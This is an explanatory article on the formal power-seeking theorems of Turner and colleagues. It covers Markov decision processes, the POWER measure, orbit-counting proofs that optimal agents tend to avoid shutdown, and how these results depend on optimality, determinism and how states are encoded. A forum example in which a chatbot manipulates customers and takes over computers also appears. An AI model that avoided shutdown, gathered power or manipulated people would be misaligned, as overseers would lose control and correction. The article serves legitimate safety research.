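# Power-seeking theorems and their assumptions: what holds for agents that are not optimal, in environments that change or are only partly observed

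## Decision processes, reward functions and the formal meaning of power

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents whose goals are unknown. They show that in simplified environments with fixed rules, the best course of action for most possible goals keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The subject is part of both reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns which actions earn numerical reward, and a longer argument over whether advanced AI systems would resist human control.

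That argument began without mathematics. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated the point with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Space, time, energy and matter, like staying switched on, help with almost any goal.

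Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful means to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He added qualifications that later summaries often omit. Knowing that agents have these shared reasons does not make their specific actions predictable, and an agent may lose more than it gains by expanding if it lacks easy ways to gather and use resources or competes with others as strong as itself.

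In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) observed that the arguments for such goals had so far been purely philosophical, and that some people found them obvious and others preposterous. One critic they cite, Waser, held that cooperation and trade are also useful for nearly every goal, so intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Benson-Tilsen and Soares replied with a model of a universe divided into regions, in which an agent has a pool of resources that widens its choice of actions. They showed that the agent loses nothing by gathering resources from a region to which it is indifferent, provided the gathering yields at least as many resources as it uses. However, the model cannot explain why anything counts as a resource, because it assumes resources from the start.

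*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a public exchange from 2019 in which well-known AI researchers still disagreed about the thesis. Alex Turner, who led the work on the first power-seeking theorems, complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that nobody in the exchange had noticed the question he thought they should be debating, which is how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, given a fixed environment and stated beliefs about the agent's goal. Answering it requires definitions of the environment, beliefs about the goal, power and optimality.

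### The environment and the goal

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, which is what "Markov" means. The agent also sees which state it is in. The process has no last step, unlike the finite decision trees of *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), where the agent stops when it reaches a final outcome.

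*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If the player goes right, it can end up with either a cherry or an apple. As an MDP, with the choice between cherry and apple as a separate state, the game has five states: start, fork, ghost, cherry and apple.

Ghost, cherry and apple are terminal states, which the agent cannot leave because every action there leads straight back to the same state. They can naturally be read as "game over", and researchers often model the shutdown of a machine in the same way. Terminal states are the simplest recurrent states, which are states that some policy returns to again and again. The start and the fork are not recurrent, because the agent passes through each at most once.

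A policy is a rule that specifies one action for each state. The player has a real choice at the start and another at the fork, which makes four policies, although the two that begin by going left produce the same behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents the agent's goal. In most of reinforcement learning, the reward function is part of the task. Turner and colleagues separate it from the task so that they can vary the goal while keeping the environment fixed. Treating reward as the goal is a simplification, and Turner and Tadepalli warn that a system trained on a reward function will not necessarily pursue that reward.

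The discount rate γ is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. An agent with γ near 1 is patient, while one with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next state. The value of a policy at a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value at every state. Every reward function has at least one optimal policy, and the value of an optimal policy at a state is called the optimal value of that state.

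### Visit distributions

A policy's value mixes two things, where the policy takes the agent and how good those places are. Turner and colleagues separate them with the visit distribution, which records the discounted time the agent spends in each state. If s₀ is the present state, s₁ the state one step later and so on, the entry for a state x is

f(x) = P(s₀ = x) + γ P(s₁ = x) + γ² P(s₂ = x) + …

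For the player at the start, with γ = 0.9, the possible visit distributions are these:

| Policy | start | fork | ghost | cherry | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| right, then cherry | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| right, then apple | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Each row adds up to 10, because the agent is always somewhere and 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ).

Value follows by multiplication. The definition of value adds up rewards step by step, but one can just as well collect all the terms that belong to the same state. The reward R(x) then appears once, multiplied by the total discounted time spent at x:

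value = the sum, over all states x, of f(x) × R(x)

In vector terms, this is the dot product of the visit distribution and the reward vector. Suppose the ghost outcome is worth 10, the cherry 5, and the apple, start and fork 0. Going left then has value 9 × 10 = 90, going right for the cherry 8.1 × 5 = 40.5, and going right for the apple 0, so the optimal choice under this reward function is to go left into the ghost.

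The table depends only on the environment and γ, so the same table can be used for every goal. The optimal value is the largest product of a row and the reward vector. Some rows can never be the only one to give that largest product. For example, if an agent can stay forever in either of two neighbouring states, the value of alternating between them is a weighted average of the values of staying in the first and of moving to the second and staying there. That average can't exceed the larger of the two values. Turner and colleagues call such visit distributions dominated and can ignore them in their proofs.

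Relabelling also becomes easy to handle. Swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry, along with the two corresponding columns of the table, leaves every product unchanged. One can therefore study the effect of changing the goal in this way by checking whether the environment offers the relabelled options.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues base their formal measure of power on a philosophical view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well an agent starting there could achieve one goal. Averaging this value over many goals gives a first measure of power. The average requires a probability distribution over reward functions. In the simplest distribution, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, which favours no state over any other.

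At the ghost the agent collects the same reward for ever. That reward averages 1/2, so with γ = 0.9 the average optimal value is 5. At the fork the agent first receives the fork's own reward, also 1/2 on average, and then whichever of the cherry and the apple is better. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3 (in general, the largest of n averages n/(n + 1)), and the total comes to 0.5 + 9 × 2/3 = 6.5. The fork wins, as it should. But at γ = 0.99 the two figures become 50 and 66.5, and they grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The fork's total also includes a reward that the agent gets merely for standing there. Turner and colleagues therefore adjust the average and name the result POWER, in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

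POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V∗(s, γ) is the optimal value at state s under reward function R, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. The rewards must be bounded for this average to be well defined.

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the present state, which the agent cannot control. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into a discounted average per step, which puts patient and impatient agents on the same scale. The remaining reward arrives at the next step or later, so V∗(s, γ) − R(s) equals γ times the best expected optimal value available at the next state. Dividing by γ removes that one step of discounting. POWER is thus the average, over goals, of the best per-step value the agent can secure from its next state onwards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which questions whether the theorems support the most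 alarming conclusions people draw from them, roughly describes the idea as the ability of agents to achieve valuable states in the future.

With the corrections in place, the ghost has POWER 1/2 and the fork has POWER 2/3, for every γ between 0 and 1. The start has POWER close to 3/4 when γ is close to 1, because the agent can still reach all three endings and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. POWER cannot exceed the average of the highest reward in the environment, which is 5/6 for five states with uniform rewards. An agent would reach this limit only if it could jump to any state in one step and stay there.

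One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. This can be true even if POWER falls after both actions. If a patient player goes right and takes the cherry, their POWER falls from about 3/4 to 2/3 to 1/2, but going right still seeks more POWER than going left, which drops it to 1/2 at once. The definition also doesn't involve other agents. An agent can have high POWER without taking anything from others, and Turner and colleagues leave open whether seeking POWER tends to disempower them.

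An older measure, empowerment, is how much information the agent's actions can carry about what it will observe n steps later. In a deterministic world, it reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose n. In one of their small environments, the result depends on whether n is even or odd, and it never settles as n grows. POWER uses the agent's discount rate instead of a chosen horizon.

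### How often an action is optimal

POWER is a property of states. To describe what an agent will do, Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the probability that some optimal policy takes that action when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. For a very patient player, the single step spent at the fork hardly counts, so the choice at the start depends on which ending has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent and uniform, each of the three endings is equally likely to have the highest, so left is optimal with probability 1/3 and right with probability 2/3. These probabilities are the same whenever the three rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

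High POWER and high optimality probability go together here, but not in every environment. Turner and colleagues construct one in which an action leading to a state with POWER 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while an action leading to a state with POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER averages how much the agent can get, so a few large gains can raise it, whereas optimality probability measures only how often an action is best. The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power therefore needs a proof, because it is not true by definition.

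It also needs a way to deal with the choice of distribution. Someone who is certain that the agent gets reward at the ghost and nowhere else should assign left an optimality probability of 1, and on that distribution the ghost has more POWER than the fork. Turner and colleagues respond by looking at what happens when the same rewards land on different states. A permutation reassigns the values of a reward function among the states, and the orbit of a reward function is everything one can obtain from it in this way. Turner and Tadepalli list the orbit for the utilities 10, 5 and 0 over the three endings:

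| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Four of the six assignments favour going right. Turner and colleagues permute rewards over all the states of an environment, which makes the orbit larger without changing the proportion that favours right. Five different rewards can be arranged in 120 ways, and 80 of these favour right for a sufficiently patient player.

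An orbit majority requires a claim of this kind to hold in every orbit, meaning that at least as many members satisfy the inequality as satisfy its opposite. Ties count for neither side. The condition is weaker than the word "majority" suggests, since an even split in every orbit would meet it. Turner and Tadepalli also use a stronger form, in which n times as many members must satisfy the inequality as satisfy its opposite. The three-ending game meets this stronger form with n = 2.

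The same counting method works for POWER, and it favours the fork over the ghost by two to one. Take the goal that gives reward 1 at the ghost and 0 elsewhere. Its orbit has five members, one for each state that could hold the reward. The fork has more POWER when the reward is at the cherry or the apple, and the ghost has more when the reward is at the ghost. They tie when the reward is at the start or the fork, because an agent at either the fork or the ghost can't reach those two states in future, and the formula subtracts the reward for standing at the fork.

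The structure of the environment determines how these votes fall. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping state labels in pairs turns the second set into part of the first. For example, swapping "ghost" with "cherry" turns the single ending on the left into one of the two endings on the right. No relabelling can turn two endings into one, so the left set does not contain a copy of the right set.

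Orbits also apply to distributions over reward functions, since one can permute a distribution by permuting every reward function in it. If a distribution draws all rewards independently from the same source, no permutation changes it, so its orbit has one member and an orbit majority is an inequality between probabilities, such as the 2/3 against 1/3 above. For any other distribution, an orbit majority counts each member of the orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this convention may not match the goals people actually specify.

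## What the original theorems prove and what they assume

Turner and colleagues prove all their main results with one counting argument. Given a small set of options and a larger one, they look for a swap of states that turns the small set into part of the larger one. The same swap pairs each goal that favors the small set with a goal that favors the larger set. So in any orbit, which is the set of goals produced by permuting the states in one goal, at least as many goals favor the larger set as favor the small one.

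### The swap argument

In the three-ending game with utilities 10, 5 and 0, only the two assignments that put the 10 on the ghost favour left. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's moves the 10 to the cherry, so both assignments turn into ones that favour right. They turn into different assignments, because repeating the swap restores the original in each case. At least as many assignments therefore favour right as favour left. The remaining two assignments put the 10 on the apple and also favour right. The swap only turns these two into each other, so in total four assignments favour right and two favour left.

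The general proof has the same shape. Let R be any goal for which the best option in the small set beats the best option in the large set, and let R′ be the goal after the swap. Then:

best small option under R′ ≤ best large option under R < best small option under R ≤ best large option under R′

The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption about R. The last inequality holds because the large set contains a copy of every option in the small set, and each copy is worth as much under R′ as the original is under R. The first inequality holds for the same reason with R and R′ exchanged, since swapping twice restores R. So R′ favours the large set. If R assigns 10 to the ghost, 0 to the cherry and 5 to the apple, the chain is 0 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

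Turner and colleagues require a relabelling that swaps states in pairs because the first step of the chain depends on it. A relabelling that cycled three states would still support the end of the chain, but not that first step.

The same argument works for probability distributions over goals, with averages or probabilities in place of single values. The results also apply when the distribution puts all its weight on one reward function, so they don't require anyone to be uncertain about the agent's goal.

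### States with more options

The main example in the paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can move to a dead end (a terminal state), a left gate or a right gate. Each gate leads to a lower and an upper state, and the agent can move between the two. On the right, it can also stay in either state indefinitely, but on the left it can stay only in the lower one and must return there from the upper one.

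From the lower left state, the agent can stay put or alternate between that state and the one above it. From the lower right state, it can do the same, or it can move to the upper state and remain there. Swapping the two lower states with each other, and the two upper states with each other, turns the two options on the left into two of the three on the right.

By Proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of all the non-dominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for an orbit majority, at every discount rate. If the first state also has a non-dominated visit distribution outside that copy, the reverse claim fails. The first state then has strictly more POWER whenever the rewards are independent draws from one bounded continuous distribution and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

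With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the dead end has POWER 1/2, the lower left state about 7/12 and the lower right state 2/3. The lower left state has less than 2/3 because an agent that prefers the upper state can occupy it only every other step.

These comparisons hold for pairs of states and can't be chained. A majority of the orbit ranks the dead end below the lower left state, and a majority ranks the lower left state below the lower right. But Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities may contain different members of the orbit, so there need not be a majority that ranks all three states in that order.

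In the three-ending game, the proposition as stated does not show that the fork has at least as much POWER as the ghost. An agent at the ghost spends every step there, including the present one, and no option at the fork matches that because the agent has to leave the fork at once. However, the lemma behind the proposition allows the comparison to leave out the present state, as the formula for POWER does. Then "ghost from the next step onwards" has an exact copy in "cherry from the next step onwards", so the fork has at least as much POWER as the ghost for an orbit majority at every γ.

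### Actions that keep options open

Proposition 6.9 moves from states to actions. Suppose the agent is choosing between two actions, and the options that follow the wide action contain a copy of the options that follow the narrow one. Then, at every discount rate, an orbit majority agrees on two things, each with a proviso:

- The wide action seeks at least as much POWER as the narrow one, provided the agent cannot come back to the present state after taking the narrow action.
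- The wide action is at least as likely to be optimal, provided no other action at the present state leads to the regions beyond these two.

The proviso about returning to the present state keeps the count of options accurate. When Turner and colleagues list the options that follow the narrow action, they assume the agent takes that action every time it is in the present state. An agent that could return and choose a different action would have more options than the list shows.

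The proviso about other actions matters because an optimal action has to beat every alternative, and the swap must leave the other alternatives as they were. Suppose left leads only to the ghost and right only to the cherry, so that the two sets are copies of each other. A third action leads to the cherry or to a new ending, a pear, on the toss of a coin, so swapping the ghost and the cherry would change it. If the rewards are independent and uniform and the player is very patient, right is optimal when the cherry has the highest reward, which has probability 1/3. Left is optimal with probability 5/12, because it is optimal when the ghost has the highest reward and also when the pear is best, the cherry is worst and the ghost's reward is above the average of the two.

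Both provisos hold in the eight-state example, because the move into the dead end doesn't lead to either gate and the agent can't return to the start. So going right tends to be optimal over going left, and tends to seek more POWER, whatever the discount rate.

In the three-ending game the proposition doesn't apply to the first move. The ghost is one step away and the cherry two, so with γ = 0.9 the player gets 9 units of discounted time with the ghost but only 8.1 with the cherry, and relabelling the states can't remove that difference. Adding one step of corridor before the ghost would fix this, because one could then swap the corridor with the fork and the ghost with the cherry. Few environments match step for step. Turner and colleagues call these symmetries hard to satisfy, and their remaining results are for agents that don't mind delay.

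### Where patient agents end up

Such agents maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Their average depends only on the cycle in which they finally settle. A recurrent state distribution records the long-run share of time that the agent spends in each state. It is the limit of a visit distribution multiplied by 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. For the ghost and the cherry, this product is 0.9 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and about 0.98 at γ = 0.99, and 1 for both in the limit. The extra step at the fork no longer affects the distribution, so each ending is a copy of the others.

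Proposition 6.12 shows that recurrent distributions alone determine POWER at γ = 1. If the recurrent distributions available from one state contain a copy of the non-dominated ones available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for a majority of the orbit, no matter how the agent reaches its cycles.

Theorem 6.13, the corresponding result about behaviour, concerns two sets of recurrent distributions that the agent can reach, where the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. If no other non-dominated distribution shares a state with either set, then for an orbit majority the larger set is at least as likely to include an optimal recurrent distribution.

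Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, then for an orbit majority, an optimal agent is at least as likely to settle into something other than the first state as to settle there. The proof only needs to swap the two states, because the first state and the alternatives to it cover every possibility, so there are no other outcomes the swap could affect.

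The eight-state example is small enough to check the dead end by hand. A goal that rewards only one state has an orbit of eight members, one for each state the reward could be at. The dead end wins when the reward is there and loses when the reward is at any of the four states beyond the gates. When the reward is at the start or at a gate, all long-run averages are zero and the vote is a tie, so the dead end loses by four votes to one overall.

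Turner and colleagues then apply the corollary to Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, so the goal can be any reward function over the game's states. In the position they describe, a ghost kills the player if the player goes left, and the game enters a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. The player can go in other directions to reach thousands of recurrent distributions that it can't reach by going left, so average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

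The thousands of terminal states that the agent can still reach by avoiding the ghost include later deaths. A "game over" state preserves the final configuration, so dying elsewhere in the maze is a different terminal state. The agent in this result keeps its choice of terminal state open, rather than valuing survival itself. Some of the goals that lead it to avoid this ghost are best achieved by dying to another one later. Turner and colleagues also describe the tendency as moving towards larger sets of potential terminal states.

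The corollary is also weaker than the numbers in the example suggest. If the agent can reach 1,000 terminal states and the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, a given terminal state is the best place to settle with probability at most 1/1,000. For an arbitrary orbit, however, the 2021 result guarantees only that the members favoring that terminal state do not outnumber those favoring the alternatives. Turner and colleagues leave open whether a million different swaps would imply a stronger incentive than one. Turner's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports later lower bounds under which the proportion of power-seeking goals grows with the power at stake.

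The corollary concerns where an agent stays, not which states it passes through. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to idle there forever, but it may well cross that spot on its way somewhere else. Entering a terminal state means staying there, so an agent that tends not to stay in one also tends not to enter one at all. Turner and colleagues use this to apply their result about cycles to shutdown. If shutdown is a terminal state and the agent could settle elsewhere, average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

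In their discussion they go further and write that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if that were physically possible. That condition is important. In the formal result, the agent avoids shutdown by choosing an available action that leads elsewhere. The corollary assumes such an action exists, but whether a real machine has one depends on the machine and its surroundings.

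Turner and colleagues also prove that reversible moves have little effect on a patient agent's POWER. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent gains or loses much POWER only through moves it can't immediately undo, such as going left in Pac-Man.

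### Seeking POWER can be a detour

These results do not show that optimal agents always head for the states with the most POWER, as the counterexample already mentioned, which Turner and colleagues give in an appendix, demonstrates. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post by Turner (TurnTrout, 2019), gives a plain version of the counterexample, in which a person chooses between college, which leads to either of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. Someone who has been to trade school can still go to college afterwards.

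Trade school keeps all three careers available and college only two. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, that gives trade school POWER 3/4 and college POWER 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal for two-thirds of goals, and trade school is optimal only for those that favor the trade. This is because reaching a college career through trade school delays it and adds no reward.

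The result requires an agent that is very patient but still discounts future reward slightly. A delay of any fixed length wouldn't lower the average reward of an agent that maximised average reward. For that agent, trade school would be one of the optimal first moves under every goal, because every career remains reachable from there. Theorem 6.13 therefore shows where such agents settle but not, in general, which action they take first.

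Even when tendencies are counted over orbits, an action can tend to seek POWER without tending to be optimal. By proposition 6.12, the trade-school move seeks at least as much POWER as the alternative for an orbit majority. But when the three careers' rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the orbit has only one member, and for that member trade school is optimal with probability 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the alternative.

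Turner wrote the post to correct an interpretation of an earlier version of the theory, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy found a problem with it. Turner concedes that the example rules out any theorem that agents seek out the most powerful future states. Some of those states are too far out of the way, depending on where the agent starts.

Optimality and POWER-seeking do coincide at a clean fork, where two actions lead to sets of cycles with no states in common and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the set containing the copy tends to be average-optimal (theorem 6.13) and to seek POWER (proposition 6.12). The choice between ghost and fruit is a clean fork, but the choice between college and trade school isn't, because the college careers can be reached from both. Turner and colleagues think, but don't prove, that clean forks are reasonably common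 in environments with irreversible actions.

### What the proofs take for granted

The copy condition and the provisos about separate regions are explicit in the theorems. Other assumptions are implicit in the Markov decision process and the word "optimal". To follow an optimal policy, an agent has to know what its actions do, know which state it is in, and find the best available plan.

Turner and colleagues show in another appendix how much depends on this. They note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with a huge number of actions. Half of the actions at the start lead to a left-hand state, from which the agent can easily reach two endings. The other half lead to a right-hand state, where one action leads to one ending, another action leads to a second, and all the rest lead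 to a third. Proposition 6.6 implies that the right-hand state has at least as much POWER for an orbit majority, since it offers three endings and the left-hand state offers two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the left-hand state is better for it in practice.

They therefore define a version of POWER relative to the policies an agent would actually use. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random has POWER 1/2 at the start of this environment. An agent that has learned everything except the two rare actions has 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws, and one that knows all the rules has 5/6. An agent like this can therefore gain power by learning. The main theorems, however, are still about agents that have nothing left to learn.

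Dropping optimality might not always weaken the case for power-seeking. Detours such as trade school are wasteful only for an agent that can work out its whole plan in advance. Kosoy and Turner discussed this, without proving it, in the comments on the 2019 post. Kosoy suggested that gaining power is more robust to errors in the agent's model of the world than taking the direct path to a goal, and Turner agreed that it is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead.

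In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues caution that many real-world tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, even superhuman ones in complex environments. They add that irregular randomness in an environment can make the copy condition hard to meet. They expect the key conclusions to generalise, partly because reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to optimal, but they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

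Turner's interpretation of the theorems has changed considerably. In his 2022 thesis, he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about these results, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He did not dispute the proofs, but objected that the post gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

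The table lists the assumptions and the results that depend on them.

| Assumption | Its work in the proofs | Results that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Makes each orbit finite, so that one can count votes, and guarantees that a best option exists | All |
| Known rules | Lets the agent tell which options it has and what they lead to | All |
| Full observation | Lets the agent match its action to the true state | All |
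| Fixed rules | Keep the set of visit distributions the same throughout | All |
| Optimal choice | Ensures that extra options never lower the value the agent obtains | All |
| Reward that depends only on the state | Makes value a product of visits and rewards, which stays the same when one swaps both together | All |
| Bounded rewards | Keep the averages in POWER well defined | 6.6, 6.12 and the POWER half of 6.9 |
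| Copy condition | Supplies the swap | All; for 6.14 it is enough that the agent could stay forever in one other state |
| Separate reachable regions | Stop the swap from disturbing other options, or the agent from returning to choose again | 6.9 and 6.13; automatic in 6.14; not needed for 6.6 or 6.12 |
| γ equal to 1 | Removes the cost of delay, so that only the final cycles matter | 6.12, 6.13 and 6.14; 6.6 and 6.9 hold for every γ |

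## Assumptions about the shape of the environment

The swap argument requires every option in the smaller set to have an exact match in the larger one. The three-ending game meets this requirement because a patient player can be certain of reaching any of the endings. Most environments other than toy examples involve some chance, and even a little is enough to make the match inexact.

### Unequal chances of success

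Suppose the player gets the fruit they reach for, cherry or apple, only nine times in ten, and otherwise gets the other one. Going left still always leads to the ghost. Each option on the right is now a lottery with a 90% and a 10% outcome. Relabelling can change which endings have those probabilities, but it can't turn 90% into 100%. The right therefore contains no copy of the left, so theorem 6.13, about where patient agents settle, doesn't apply.

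The theorem's conclusion also fails. Consider the three goals that give 0 to one ending and 1 to the other two. If the ghost gets the 0, going right is better. If the cherry or the apple gets it, going right is worth 0.9 and going left is worth 1, because only going left to the ghost is certain to avoid the bad ending. So two of the three goals favour the ghost, and this holds for any nonzero chance of a fumble, however small.

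The change has little effect for other goals. With utilities 10, 5 and 0, going right is still optimal for four of the six assignments, because a 90% chance of 10 is worth more than a certain 5. The fumble means the guarantee no longer holds for every orbit, but if the three rewards are independent and uniform, the probability that going right is optimal falls only from 0.67 to 0.63.

Randomness also limits the application to Pac-Man. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two states in which the agent can be certain of settling. If the ghosts move at random and the "game over" state records where they were, a player who survives the next move can't guarantee reaching any particular final state, so the corollary no longer shows that optimal players tend to avoid dying immediately.

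Turner and colleagues concede that "irregular" randomness can make theorem 6.13 hard to apply. Noise that affects both regions in the same way does not cause this problem. For example, if going left led to one ghost 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, swapping the two ghosts with the two fruits would restore the match.

They expect many of the environments used in reinforcement learning to be regular enough. Their example is a robot that can move reliably among three similar rooms, where the long-run options in one room are copies of those in the next. The rooms needn't be identical, since a room with extra resting places still contains a copy of the options in a room with fewer. But having more options doesn't help if they are of a different kind. For example, a guard who patrols between two posts spends half the time at each, while a guard who patrols three spends a third of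 the time at each. Even a hundred different three-post patrols would contain no copy of the two-post patrol, because relabelling the posts doesn't change how the time is divided.

### Nearly matching regions

A weaker version of the swap argument still works when the match is slightly off. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each option in the small set, after the swap, can be turned into some option in the large set by moving at most a share t of the probability. In the fumbling game, t is 0.1. Each of the two inequalities that relied on exact copies now has an error of at most t. So if the small set wins by more than 2t under a goal R, the large set wins under the swapped goal R′.

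Each goal that favours the narrow side by more than 2t is therefore still matched by a separate goal that favours the wide side. The argument doesn't cover goals that favour the narrow side by 2t or less, such as the troublesome goal above, which favours the ghost by only 0.1 when the threshold is 0.2. How much this gap matters depends on how many goals fall inside it, which the environment alone doesn't determine.

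Turner and colleagues left "almost similar" sets to future work. The closest later result, from Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna's *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), addresses a different question, namely whether an agent that shuts down in one environment will also shut down in a similar one. They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, under which two environments are close if their states yield similar rewards and lead to similar futures. The two environments can have different numbers of states. In one of their examples, a single state splits into two that together behave much like the original.

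Their theorem assumes an environment in which every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in fewer than N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of optimal then takes fewer than N + 1 steps, unless it "plays dead", meaning it goes to a state that closely resembles shutdown but has a way out. An arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state, and the agent may then never shut down. The theorem concerns a known reward function and involves no vote over goals, so it isn't an approximate version of theorem 6.13.

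### Moves that can be undone

By proposition 5.5, a patient agent gains or loses little POWER through a move it can undo in one step. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, the change is at most 0.01. This is because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step and then act as it would have if it had started there. It loses at most one step's worth of reward, which is a fraction 1 − γ of the discounted total.

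By the same reasoning, if getting back takes k steps, the limit becomes the range of the rewards multiplied by 1 − γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, this factor is about 0.10 for ten steps and 0.63 for a hundred. Whether a move is effectively reversible therefore depends on the agent's discount factor as well as on the environment.

A small change to the three-ending game shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose the ghost no longer ends the game, and the player can either stay with it or step back to the start. For a very patient player, the ghost's POWER rises from 1/2 to about 3/4, because all three endings remain available from there. The fork still has POWER 2/3, so going left now seeks more POWER than going right. But if the player discounts the future even slightly and the rewards are independent and uniform, going right is still optimal with probability close to 2/3, because the ghost is a detour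 for a player who wants fruit. The game is now like the choice between college and trade school.

This matters for shutdown, which the theorems treat as final. If a machine is certain to restart after a short pause, in the same state as before, a patient agent loses very little POWER by being off. Proposition 5.5 does not guarantee this if the restart is uncertain or slow, or if the machine comes back altered.

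Turner and colleagues also discuss a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options and can't be undone, so proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. But they may still break it later. Suppose the room has as many resting positions with the vase broken as with it whole, and the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Then for half of all goals, the best resting position is one with a broken vase, and a very patient robot with such a goal will eventually break it.

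Theorem 6.13 covers the robot's final position but not the moment the vase breaks. It has implications for the next action only when the agent faces a choice it can't undo, and the strong conclusions about shutdown all concern choices of this kind.

### What counts as one state

The more alternatives to shutdown an environment offers, the stronger the conclusion. In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli use the eight-state example, in which the agent can stay forever at the dead end or at any of three other states. They prove that avoiding the dead end is average-optimal for at least three-quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only half. They add that perhaps only one in a million reward functions over states makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. Such figures depend on what the modeller counts as a single state.

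A forum user called ofer raised this problem with the example of a student who writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the content of the blog, different histories can never lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. When rewards are independent draws from one distribution, adding the blog therefore gives every state equal POWER.

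Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that he once shared this worry but now thinks it is mistaken. Designers determine the states when they decide what information the agent receives and what actions it can send out. Saying that the ghost ending is secretly "5 googolplex different terminal states" would be a false factual claim about the agent's encoding. If it were true, Turner says, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

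In a comment on another copy of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, one reader objects that the encoding is a choice. A designer could describe Pac-Man with only three states: the start, the ghost and "live happily ever after". Each direction would then lead to one ending, and going right would no longer count as power-seeking. Turner answers that a forecaster should start from the real dynamics, consider the encodings that designers might use, and assign a distribution of goals to each encoding before applying the theorems. He finds it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but doesn't claim to have shown it.

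A second exchange in those comments concerns a sales chatbot whose state permanently records every message it sends. POWER is then the same everywhere, and Turner accepts that optimal policies have no general tendency to seek power. Ofer replies that a chatbot rewarded for a customer's payments might still do best by manipulating the customer and taking over computers. Both can be right, because equal POWER means that goals in general don't favour one branch of the tree over another, but one particular goal can still strongly favour a dangerous branch.

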